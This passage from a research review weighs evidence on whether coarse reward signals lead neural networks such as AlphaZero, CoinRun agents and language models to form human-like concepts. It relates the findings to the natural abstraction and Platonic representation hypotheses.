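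Some agreement with Stockfish is also to be expected. Programmers kept concepts like king safety in Stockfish because they help predict who will win, and AlphaZero's value output learns to predict the same thing. The study is good evidence that chess itself leads different learners to some of the same concepts, but weaker evidence that reward would produce concepts people developed for other purposes.

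### Concepts that human play lacks

Probes like these can find only concepts that people have already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that AlphaZero uses but that do not appear in human games.

They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, over a layer's activations, z. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with inferior lines it had also explored. They then looked for a v with mostly zero entries that makes the weighted sum v·z higher at each step of the preferred line than at the same step of the inferior ones. For example, suppose two units have activations (3, 1) and then (4, 1) along the preferred line, and (1, 2) and then (2, 3) along an inferior line. The weights (1, 0) are enough, because 3 is greater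 than 1 and 4 is greater than 2.

Many lists of weights found this way apply to only one position or represent familiar ideas, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. First, they tested whether each concept could be taught. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which seldom chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if this version learned more from these examples than from random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

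The second filter tested novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each v from the main patterns of network activity in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. This test measures novelty relative to recorded human games as AlphaZero's network represents them, so an idea that a grandmaster knows could still pass if it seldom appears in those games.

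Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each attempted puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
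| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 25% | 47% |

Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provokes a small pawn move near Black's king and later gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, trading 9 points for 6 by the conventional values. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are familiar ideas, but the grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles for it. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmaster solved two of the four new puzzles.

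These gains are promising, but the experiment had only four participants and no group that studied random AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have prompted the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general. The tests on earlier versions of AlphaZero did include random positions, so the evidence that the concepts can be taught is stronger for networks than for people.

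### Varied environments and readable features

In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the end of each level, and its only reward is a fixed bonus for getting the coin. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) trained a network with five convolutional layers on about two billion steps of this game, using randomly generated levels. They grouped the units of the third layer into a few combined features and calculated how each feature affected the network's value estimate and actions. Various features responded to coins, enemies, boxes or circular saws, although nobody had labelled these objects.

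To test whether the network used these features, Hilton and colleagues edited its weights to block the feature for saws. The agent then failed 12.76% of levels because of saws, up from 0.37%, while other failures hardly changed. This test comes closer to Freiesleben's second condition than the ski-resort experiment did, because the researchers first identified the concept and then removed it. But when they made the saws invisible instead, the agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the network must have other ways of detecting saws.

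Hilton and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels. Two researchers rated what share of each network's features were interpretable. A feature counted as interpretable if it consistently responded to the same objects and had a sensible effect on the value estimate. The table shows their ratings, averaged over two networks per condition.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Interpretable features |
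|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

All the networks, including those with unreadable features, learned to earn the reward, completing over 99% of their training levels. The network trained on only 100 levels appeared to have memorised how many steps remained, using irrelevant background objects. Because the reward and the game's rules stayed the same, this experiment shows the effect of the environment more clearly than studies that compare different games.

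These results led Hilton and colleagues to propose the diversity hypothesis, which says that whether a network develops readable features for visual patterns, objects or game rules usually depends on whether those things vary enough in its training environment. In CoinRun, the arrangement of objects varies a lot, and the readable features were in the layer that locates objects. The game has only a few visual patterns and simple rules, and the layers before and after that one were much harder to interpret.

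Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". The ratings were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Adding random variation to the game's graphics also did not make another method of visualising features work. Still, the trend fits Xie and colleagues' finding that varied images made object categories more readable even when a network learned only spatial properties.

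Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024), in *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, also found that an agent's surroundings affect what it has to learn, even when its goal stays the same. Their agent moved through a three-dimensional world, and its only goal was to survive. The more varied and visually complex the food was, the more complex a vision network the agent needed. This result is about the size of the network, and doesn't show whether its features resemble human concepts.

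Variety in training helps only if it separates the intended concept from its substitutes. The coin in CoinRun is normally at the end of the level, on the right, so running right earns the same reward as seeking the coin. Researchers later found that agents trained this way kept running right and ignored the coin when the coin was somewhere else. A network may contain a good coin detector and still control an agent that doesn't pursue coins, so finding a concept in a network does not establish the agent's goal.

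### One visual network with eight training targets

Lindsay, Merel and colleagues (2021) compared reward with other training signals in *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs*. They used a simulated rodent with four tasks, including jumping over gaps and finding orbs in a maze. A small ResNet processed what the rodent saw. They trained this network through reinforcement learning, then used images from the rodent's exploration to train networks of the same design on seven other targets.

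Lindsay and colleagues measured how many principal components were needed to explain 85% of the variance in each network's last visual layer. A higher number means that the layer's activity varies in more independent ways.

| What the network learned to do | Components needed |
|---|---|
| Predict the reward that follows an image | 1.3 |
| Estimate the rodent's orientation | 3.7 |
| Identify which of the four tasks is under way | 4.3 |
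| Decide whether two images are consecutive | 5.3 |
| All three supervised tasks (reward, orientation and task) | 7.0 |
| Reconstruct the image (variational autoencoder) | 8.0 |
| Reconstruct the image (standard autoencoder) | 10.7 |
| Control the rodent to earn reward | 22 |

The first and last networks in the table both learned from a scalar reward. Predicting the next reward requires little more than one dimension, but to earn reward an agent has to navigate, recognise its task and plan. The number of values a reward can take is therefore a poor guide to how much detail a network needs to obtain it.

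The reward-trained network differed most from the others under RSA. Its individual units were also more selective, each responding strongly to fewer images. In most layers, the networks most similar to it included those that identified the task, and a linear classifier could accurately identify the current task from its activity. So the agent had learned at least one useful broad distinction, the one between tasks, without a label for it.

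Lindsay and colleagues trained networks to copy the agent's individual movements, to test whether the 38 control outputs of the rodent's body explain the 22 components. Vision alone predicted the movements poorly, and a network that also received information about the body's position learned not to use vision. They conclude that the agent uses vision mainly for goals and longer-term plans.

Reward may not create the high number of components. The untrained networks also had many in their last layer, so the other training targets may have removed variation that reinforcement learning preserved. Lindsay and colleagues could train only one agent, and its visual network was part of a larger system with memory and a sense of body position. These differences make it hard to attribute the whole gap to reward.

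The study compared the networks with mice rather than people. On natural photographs, the second recorded layer of the reward-trained network was on average the best match for all five areas of mouse visual cortex, although some individual networks trained to recognise consecutive images did better. Networks trained only to predict reward were also among the best overall. Training on a very simple target can therefore produce a good match to mouse cortex, even though it leaves the last layer with barely more than one dimension.

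Evidence from primates is less favourable to reward-trained networks. Piriyajitakonkij, Itthipuripat and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Predict Visual Responses in the Brain*, trained networks to play a three-dimensional computer game. These networks predicted responses in early visual areas about as well as a supervised network, but the supervised network did better in higher areas. Early areas are a weak test, since even untrained networks can predict their responses well. The reward-trained networks may have done worse in higher areas because of the reward signal or because they learned in a game world, and this preliminary comparison does not separate the two.

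### Changing only the reward

These experiments are better evidence about the effects of the environment and the task than about the coarseness of reward. Hilton and colleagues varied the environment but kept the reward fixed. Lindsay and colleagues kept the images and the visual network's design the same but changed the task. The AlphaZero studies examined a single combination of game, reward and search. Mehta and Bonner changed only the granularity of labels, but none of these experiments changed only how finely the reward distinguishes between outcomes.

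The effect of reward granularity on an agent's concepts is difficult to test with a live agent. If one agent receives a reward after every useful move and another only at the end of the game, they will soon play differently and encounter different positions. Any difference in their concepts could then come from the reward, the positions, or both.

Researchers could solve this problem by storing the positions from a completed AlphaZero run and training two new networks of the same design on them. One would learn to predict only whether each game ended in a win, draw or loss, and the other would also learn to predict the search's move probabilities. The first would receive at most 1.6 bits of feedback per game. Applying McGrath and colleagues' probes to both would show which chess concepts depend on the finer signal.

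## Language models and human concepts, before and after reinforcement learning

Language models first get fine feedback, as they learn to predict text one word at a time. Many then get coarse feedback, a single reward for a whole answer. Some developers publish the weights from each stage, so researchers can compare the same network before and after the coarse feedback. However, the text from the first stage already contains human categories.

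### From the next word to the whole answer

During pretraining, the first stage, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token in a passage supplies at most about 15.6 bits, so a 500-token passage supplies at most about 7,800. The model can learn from this signal to distinguish a robin from a sparrow, but the signal also favours similar representations for the two, because both words occur near *nest* and *sang*, and what the model learns about one helps it predict the text around the other.

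Post-training turns the resulting base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which applies the same next-token loss to example answers. Many developers then train the model on human preferences. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as using a separate reward model, which learns what people prefer and gives each answer one score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model and instead uses pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

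In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance against the known solution to a mathematics problem. In the simplest version, described in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and any other answer gets 0. A 500-token answer therefore receives at most one bit of feedback, or 1/500 of a bit per token.

### Broad categories without typical members

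*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) compares the word representations of over 40 language models, most of them base models, with data from three classic psychology studies. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories and include ratings of how typical each item is of its category. For example, an orange is a more typical fruit than a squash.

Shani and colleagues used the k-means algorithm to sort each model's representations into as many clusters as there were human categories, then scored the agreement between clusters and categories from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The score averaged about 0.55 across models when taken from each model's best layer. BERT, with only 340 million weights, reached 0.60, as high as models a hundred times larger. For the input layer, the paper gives an average of about 0.45, but an appendix table lists no score above 0.29, so the exact level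 of agreement there is less certain.

The broad categories appear early in pretraining. In one model, OLMo-7B, agreement rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. This training used no reward, so broad categories can evidently form under a fine-grained signal.

The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's representation was to that of its category name, such as *robin* to *bird*, and correlated this with people's ratings of how typical the item was. The correlation was below 0.2 for most decoders, the type of model behind chatbots. It was 0.32 to 0.44 for Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words around it. The layers that separated categories best usually matched the typicality ratings less well than the input layer did.

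To compare how efficiently models and people categorise, Shani and colleagues scored each set of clusters with

L = I + β × D

where D is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its cluster, and β, which they set to 1, weights the two terms. I is the number of bits that an item's cluster reveals about which item it is. For n items in clusters of sizes n_c, it equals log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n_c log₂ n_c. A low score means that a few compact clusters describe the items well.

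Suppose there are eight items, four birds and four tools. One cluster for everything gives I = 0, two clusters of four give 3 − 2 = 1 bit, and eight separate clusters give 3 bits. If D is 4 with one cluster, 0.5 with two and 0 with eight, the scores (I + D) are 4, 1.5 and 3. The division into birds and tools is best because it has the lowest score.

The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour statistical compression, while people keep details that help with flexible reasoning. But the formula gives the models an advantage. The distances in D come from the model's own representations, and k-means is designed to minimise those distances. People formed their categories without access to that space, so their higher scores are weak evidence that human concepts are inefficient. The typicality result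 doesn't have this problem.

### Similarity dimensions from millions of choices

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave models the odd-one-out task that people had done for THINGS. GPT-3.5 read the name and a short definition of each object, while the multimodal Gemini Pro Vision saw photographs. Each model judged 4.7 million triples, and Du and colleagues summarised its choices with 66 numbers per object, as Hebart and colleagues had done for people.

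These numbers contained clear categories. A simple classifier sorted objects into 18 broad categories with 83% accuracy using GPT-3.5's numbers, 78% using Gemini's and 87% using the human ones. 31 of GPT-3.5's 66 dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. Unlike people, the models had no dimensions for colours such as red or black, but they had extra ones for some narrower groups, such as vegetables and headwear.

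Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with fMRI recordings from the Natural Scenes Dataset, after estimating each dimension's value for the scenes people had viewed. Under RSA, GPT-3.5's dimensions scored about 60% as high as the dimensions from human choices, and Gemini's about 85%. When a separate regression reweighted the dimensions for each voxel, GPT-3.5's reached about 90% of the human-derived score and Gemini's nearly matched it. As in Mehta and Bonner's experiments, reweighting removed much of the difference between models.

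### How both findings can be right

Both studies found human-like broad categories. Their results on finer structure seem to conflict, but the studies tested different things. Random THINGS triples mostly test broad distinctions, so a model can do well on them without representing a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin.

The studies also measured similarity in different ways. Shani and colleagues used distances between internal representations, in which features that vary more count for more. Du and colleagues used models' answers, which can draw on whichever features suit the question. They also compared Llama 3.1's answers with its internal distances for 48 objects. The two sets of similarities correlated at only 0.55, although they matched human similarities about equally well (0.51 for answers and 0.49 for distances). In the multimodal Qwen2-VL, answers matched human similarities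 much better than distances did (0.70 against 0.42), but the distances came only from the part of the model that processes images.

Even a model's answers can imply different similarities between objects, depending on the question. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated similarities from a model in two ways. Estimates based on the features the model attributed to each object explained 89% of the variance in people's pairwise similarity ratings, while estimates from its judgments of triples explained 69%. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) found that small models often agreed with the majority of people about which terms are similar, but the distances between the models' internal representations did not accurately reflect where people disagreed.

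The two main studies also tested different kinds of models. Du and colleagues questioned finished assistants, whereas most of the models in Shani and colleagues' study had no post-training. If post-training changes how a model represents concepts, it could account for some of the gap between the two studies.

### What reinforcement learning changes inside a model

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that reinforcement learning changes a language model's representations very little. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Like RSA, it compares how two networks arrange the same inputs, and it equals 1 if the arrangements differ only by rotation and overall scale. *PRISM* (2026) compares three models before and after reinforcement learning and reports CKA above 0.998 at every layer.

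Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes a model's representations more than reinforcement learning does. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared models trained by each method to similar accuracy on a new task, using a version of CKA that focuses on each input's nearest neighbours. Similarity to the base model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) and *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) also found smaller shifts under reinforcement learning than under SFT.

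Like RSA, CKA can miss fine changes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) instead followed individual features, using a sparse autoencoder that was fitted once and then kept fixed. The features active before and after training had an overlap of 0.716, where 1 means the two sets are identical. The autoencoder always activates 32 features at a time, so if the overlap refers to one position in a text, about 27 features stayed the same and 5 changed. This is a noticeable change, but it doesn't show whether any of the features represented categories such as *bird*.

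The evidence on which layers change is mixed. In the autoencoder study, the largest change in any feature was 0.013 in layers 6 and 13 and 0.060 in layer 27, near the output. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) also found that similarity to the original model fell smoothly with depth. But Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, copied activations between a small Llama model and its preference-tuned version, and found that the middle layers determined whether the model behaved as the preference training intended. These findings are compatible because later layers receive the output of earlier ones, so a change in the middle can grow on its way to the output even if the later layers' own weights hardly change. Chaudhury also studied only one model, and preference tuning may work differently from training on checkable answers.

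The small changes may be due to the source of the training answers rather than the coarseness of the reward. Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on answers it has just produced, which already had a fair probability under the model. SFT uses answers written elsewhere, which may require larger changes whatever the granularity of the signal.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence against a simple effect of granularity. The researchers measured the effective number of directions in which a model's last-layer activity varies. This number is 4 if the variance is spread evenly over four directions, but about 1.2 if one direction has 97% of it and the other three have 1% each. In a family of Llama-based models, SFT and DPO increased the number, while RLVR reduced it. DPO's signal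 is a choice between two answers and RLVR's is a verdict of right or wrong, so both carry at most one bit. These two equally coarse signals changed the representations in opposite ways.

### Does post-training bring models closer to people?

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested 77 models on 128 THINGS objects. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more like a third, and the researchers turned its answers into a map of the objects. They rotated and scaled this map to fit the human map as closely as possible, and calculated how much of the human map's variance it explained.

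Of all the properties tested, instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of how well a model matched people, with tuned models matching better. For four models, Studdiford and colleagues could also compare successive stages of training.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instella 3B | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.374 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.358 | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.424 |
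| OLMo 13B | 0.299 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.241 |

DPO raised the match with people in all four models. RLVR then raised it in one, barely changed it in another and sharply reduced it in the third, so the coarse, checkable reward had no consistent effect. The gains from the earlier stages may partly reflect better skill at following the test's instructions. A base model may have trouble replying with one of two names as told, and the match with people had a correlation of 0.68 with scores on an instruction-following test.

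On a much wider range of tasks, post-training made models less human-like. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability models gave to each person's responses. Base models nearly always predicted these responses better than their post-trained versions did. The average effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning training, but larger in newer generations of the Qwen models.

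Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers removes human biases that the base model had learned. That would make a model worse at predicting people's mistakes, but not necessarily at judging whether a lion is more like a hyena or a banjo. Whether post-training improves or worsens predictions of people also depends on what the model is trained to do. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from psychology experiments, predicted people better than its base model did, even on new tasks.

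Both studies used the models' outputs. No published study seems to compare the hidden layers of a language model with human categories before and after reinforcement learning. The OLMo checkpoints would make such a study possible. Researchers could put the items from Shani and colleagues' study into a neutral sentence, such as "This is a robin", and measure agreement with human categories and typicality at every layer, before and after RLVR. They could also test similarities within a category separately from those between categories.

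Such a study would need a control to isolate the effect of the coarse reward. This could be a second copy of the model, trained with next-token prediction on the correct answers from the RLVR run. If both copies moved equally far towards or away from human categories, the answers would be a more likely cause than the reward. Most representations change little during reinforcement learning, so the experiment would also need several training runs to distinguish a small effect from chance.

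### Agreement copied from text

A language model's agreement with people about concepts may come from its training text. People write about robins as birds and chairs as furniture, and they mention related things together. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* finds that models organise concepts in much the same way as public knowledge bases such as WikiData, and suggests that the models absorb this collective knowledge from raw text.

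The success of simple word statistics supports this explanation. Word2Vec and GloVe matched human categories about as well as modern models in Shani and colleagues' study. FastText, another method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, did notably well in Studdiford and colleagues' comparison. In Du and colleagues' experiment, even the questions to GPT-3.5 contained some human categories, because they included dictionary definitions, which often name a broader class. A mouse, for example, is typically defined as a small rodent.

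Human-like categories in a language model are therefore poor evidence that next-token prediction, or any other level of granularity, produces such categories by itself. Rewards for correct mathematics answers add no new information about animals or furniture, so if the model's categories matched people's more closely after RLVR, it would be harder to explain the change as new copying of human categories. But the reward could strengthen categories the model had already learned from text.

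Separating the effect of the training signal from that of the text requires networks that learn from similar material in different ways. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, using a small artificial language about a board game. They scanned 102 adults on the first of seven days of learning the language, during which the adults judged whether sentences were grammatical and received feedback. They also trained small transformers of the same design on the language from scratch. One predicted the next token, another learned from labels of *grammatical* or *ungrammatical*, and a third received a reward for judging correctly.

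Under RSA, the prediction network uniquely explained the largest share of the brain patterns, even though the people had learned from right-or-wrong feedback. The label network matched fewer brain areas, and these varied between training runs. The reward network judged 96% of sentences correctly on average over ten runs but did not significantly match brain activity. The reward and label networks received equally coarse feedback, so granularity alone can't explain the difference between them.

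By the end of training, the network trained on coarse labels matched people's pattern of grammaticality judgments more closely than the prediction network did, but it had the advantage of being trained on that task. The networks' training material also differed somewhat. The experiment concerned grammar, so its results may not carry over to categories of objects.

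## What the evidence implies for the natural abstraction hypothesis

If learners trained on very different feedback end up with the same concepts, those concepts probably depend more on the world than on the feedback. John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, divides it into three claims: a few numbers can summarize the information about a system that is relevant far away from it, these summaries are the concepts people use every day, and many kinds of learner will find them.

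AISafety.info illustrates the first claim with a wheel. Describing every atom in a wheel would take over 10²⁶ numbers, but a few numbers for properties such as its shape and how fast it turns are enough to predict how it affects other things. Experiments on training signals mostly test the third claim, and comparisons between networks and people also test the second.

### A natural latent in two photographs

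Wentworth and Lorell (2025) state the convergence claim mathematically in *Natural Latents*. A latent is a variable that a learner doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. They call a latent natural if it satisfies mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that the observations are independent of one another once the latent is known. Redundancy means that each observation alone determines the latent.

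Suppose a learner sees two photographs of the same pet, which is equally likely to be a dog or a cat. Each photograph is bright or dim, independently of the other. The species is a natural latent because it meets two conditions. It mediates between the photographs, meaning that once the species is known, seeing one photograph doesn't help predict the other. It is also redundant, meaning that either photograph reveals it. A latent that also records the brightness of the first photograph still mediates, but it isn't redundant because the second photograph doesn't reveal that brightness. A latent that records nothing is trivially redundant, but it doesn't explain why both photographs always show the same species.

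Now suppose another learner explains the photographs with some other latent, B, that also mediates. Given B, the photographs are independent, so the species in the first is independent of the species in the second. But the two species are always the same, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is certain, so B must determine the species, whatever else it contains. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that there is no such guarantee without redundancy, because the other learner could use the whole first photograph as its latent.

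The theorem also holds approximately. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The same side usually comes up more often in both batches, so seeing one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

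None of this evidence singles out a level of abstraction such as *dog* or *mammal*. In a photograph of a Dalmatian, two small patches may each be enough to identify a dog. But *dog* doesn't mediate between them, because even among photographs of dogs, spots in one patch make spots in the other more likely. *Dalmatian* accounts for this correlation, but a patch that shows only a nose may not reveal the breed. Neither concept is exactly natural, and which one comes closer depends on the size of the patches.

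The theorem also assumes that both learners make the same predictions about the observations and that their latents explain everything the observations share. A network trained to sort photographs into eight classes doesn't have to predict the photographs, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect natural latents more widely. A system with limited capacity should favour the smallest variable that explains what the observations share, and a system with unreliable inputs should track information that many of them reveal. This may well describe neural networks, but the argument only makes it plausible and doesn't prove it.

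### One set of concepts or a limited menu

The strong form of the hypothesis is that capable learners will share a single set of abstractions. The weak form is that the number of useful abstractions is limited, and different learners may use different ones.

Differences between human cultures already count against the strong form. Traditional Polynesian navigators keep track of a voyage by imagining how a third island, which need not exist, moves against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, and the navigators found Western charts hard to understand. People with nearly identical brains had developed different ways of representing the same sea. The weak form allows for this, since both methods may be among a small number that work.

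Wentworth's position is closer to the weak form than the phrase "natural abstraction" suggests. He expects the available abstractions to be roughly discrete and each learner to use some of them. For example, if a set of points forms six clumps arranged in two rows and three columns, one clustering algorithm may return the six clumps, another the two rows, and another the three columns. No sensible algorithm would return a cluster made of half of one clump and a third of another.

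The difference matters for AI safety. If the strong form is true, people can expect to find their own concepts inside any sufficiently capable system. If only the weak form is true, they have to check which concepts each system uses.

The rival view is that networks learn whatever groups their labels and tasks reward, and that these match human groups when people, or models trained on human data, chose the feedback. The three views predict different results when the labels change but the photographs stay the same.

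| Labels | One shared set | Limited menu | Labels and tasks decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight sensible classes instead of 1,000 | Little change | Broad groups gain weight and narrow ones lose it | Only the eight groups remain distinct |
| Classes merged in arbitrary pairs | The original classes stay separate | The original classes stay separate | Each pair becomes one group |
| Classes that cut across natural groups | Natural groups still form | Natural groups form only as far as they help | The new groups replace them |

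The results for sensible classes fit the limited menu best. Mehta and Bonner's eight-class networks matched human similarity judgments much better than their 1,000-class networks did, which is more than "little change". But coarse labels don't erase all finer distinctions, since Xu and colleagues' network retained some within its 11 broad classes.

A defender of the strong form could answer that Mehta and Bonner's scores measure how much weight a network gives to each distinction, while the hypothesis is about what information the network contains. Their encoding models partly support this answer, since coarse and fine networks predicted brain activity about equally well once regression could reweight the units. However, a version of the hypothesis that ignores weight doesn't predict which things a network treats as most alike, and that is a large part of having a concept.

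### Whether the structure is already in the images

The best argument that coarse signals are enough starts from Rosch's observation that attributes occur together. Photographs of birds, for example, resemble one another in many ways at once. A detector for wings or beaks is useful for many images, and such features reinforce one another. A network with limited capacity should therefore find these clusters of attributes whether or not anyone names them. If so, the network can learn most of what it needs from the photographs, which each contain thousands of colour values, and two or three bits of feedback only have to indicate which of the existing divisions matter.

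When Yang and colleagues merged unrelated classes under one label, the original classes reappeared inside the network, as the argument predicts. But when Mehta and Bonner derived eight classes from raw pixels, the trained networks matched people less well than untrained ones did, which counts against it.

The two experiments differ in whether the labels kept natural groups together. Merging airplanes and dogs into one class keeps all airplanes together, so recognising airplanes still helps predict the label. Pixel-based classes can put one airplane in a bright class and another in a dark one, so recognising airplanes is of little use, and training rewards sensitivity to brightness and position instead. The images had the same kind of structure in both experiments, but only the merged labels made it useful to learn.

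So coarse signals can be enough if their boundaries mostly follow the natural groups. Their classes don't have to match human taxonomy, and can even combine things that no person would, but they shouldn't split the natural groups. This is a substantial concession to the rival view, because the outcome then depends on the signal. It also gives the hypothesis some support, since a signal with no separate class for *dog* can still produce a cluster of dogs.

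The idea of a limited menu of abstractions has passed these tests partly because it rules out so little. A network that performed well on varied images using groupings that no human could recognise or learn would be strong evidence against it. The pixel-trained networks are an obvious place to look, but a low similarity score doesn't show which groupings they learned instead of human ones.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

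A separate line of research compares models with one another. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. In their view, images and text both reflect the same underlying world, and better models recover more of it.

Their measure compares nearest neighbours. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, a vision model finds the ten most similar pictures and a language model finds the ten most similar captions. If three of those captions belong to three of those pictures, the score is 0.3, and the two models' overall score is the average over all 1,024. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to share more neighbours with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of a set of varied tasks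 were also more similar to one another.

Huh and colleagues attribute the convergence of networks' representations partly to the number of tasks the networks are trained on. Fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few, so each added task narrows the choice. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that coarse training signals are enough to produce human-like concepts. One broad classification task excludes very few representations, so networks trained on it should be able to develop different ones. If their representations still resemble people's, then the images, the network's design or the choice of classes must be excluding many of the alternatives.

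However, the number of tasks is separate from how fine-grained each task is. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues from theory that networks can converge on a shared representation as long as their tasks together span the structure of the data. Several yes-or-no questions could do this if they concern different properties. For example, asking whether an object is natural or manufactured, small or large, and indoor or outdoor covers three properties, but not colour. A coarse signal would then be limited mainly by the properties it leaves out.

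Chen and Bonner's universal dimensions offer more direct evidence on training signals. The dimensions that vision networks shared most widely were also the most similar to those in the human brain, while dimensions peculiar to one network tended to match the brain less well. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain if each network's task determines its concepts.

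But a few dimensions account for most of the RSA score, so the finding supports convergence only on a few prominent distinctions. It doesn't show whether networks also converge on finer ones.

### Re-tests of convergence

Several groups re-examined the Platonic hypothesis in 2026. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that model size can inflate similarity scores. Models with more units per layer can look similar by chance when there are few test items. Models with more layers also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the highest-scoring pair.

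To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing between pictures and captions many times and recalculated the best score each time. This gives a threshold t that unrelated representations would rarely exceed. The corrected score is (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if the original score s is below t. A score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured with CKA, which compares whole arrangements, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured by shared nearest neighbours. They conclude that models converge on which things are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement or the distances.

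Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) dispute in *Back into Plato's Cave* that these neighbours are evidence of fine agreement. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, because there is nothing closer. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the vision model could find a car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption about the same make of car.

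| Items to search | Shared neighbours out of 10, on average |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.35 |
| 15 million | 0.08 |

Two vision models or two language models still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours in large collections, so the harder search alone doesn't explain the drop in agreement between vision and language models. That agreement stayed stable as the collection grew if the neighbourhood was always 1% of all items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange items differently within them.

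Their tests on ImageNet are less clear-cut. They used RSA to compare vision models with language models, with agreement between two vision models as the standard. For the average positions of whole classes, vision and language models scored 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 scored by the least similar pair of vision models. For the order of images within a class, they reached 77–85% of the standard. By this measure, agreement within classes is not obviously worse than agreement between them. The evidence against fine convergence comes more from the neighbour test.

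The tendency of more capable language models to be more similar to vision models has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, and found that the newer models no longer became more similar to vision models as they improved on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. The original trend partly continued on two measures closer to predicting text.

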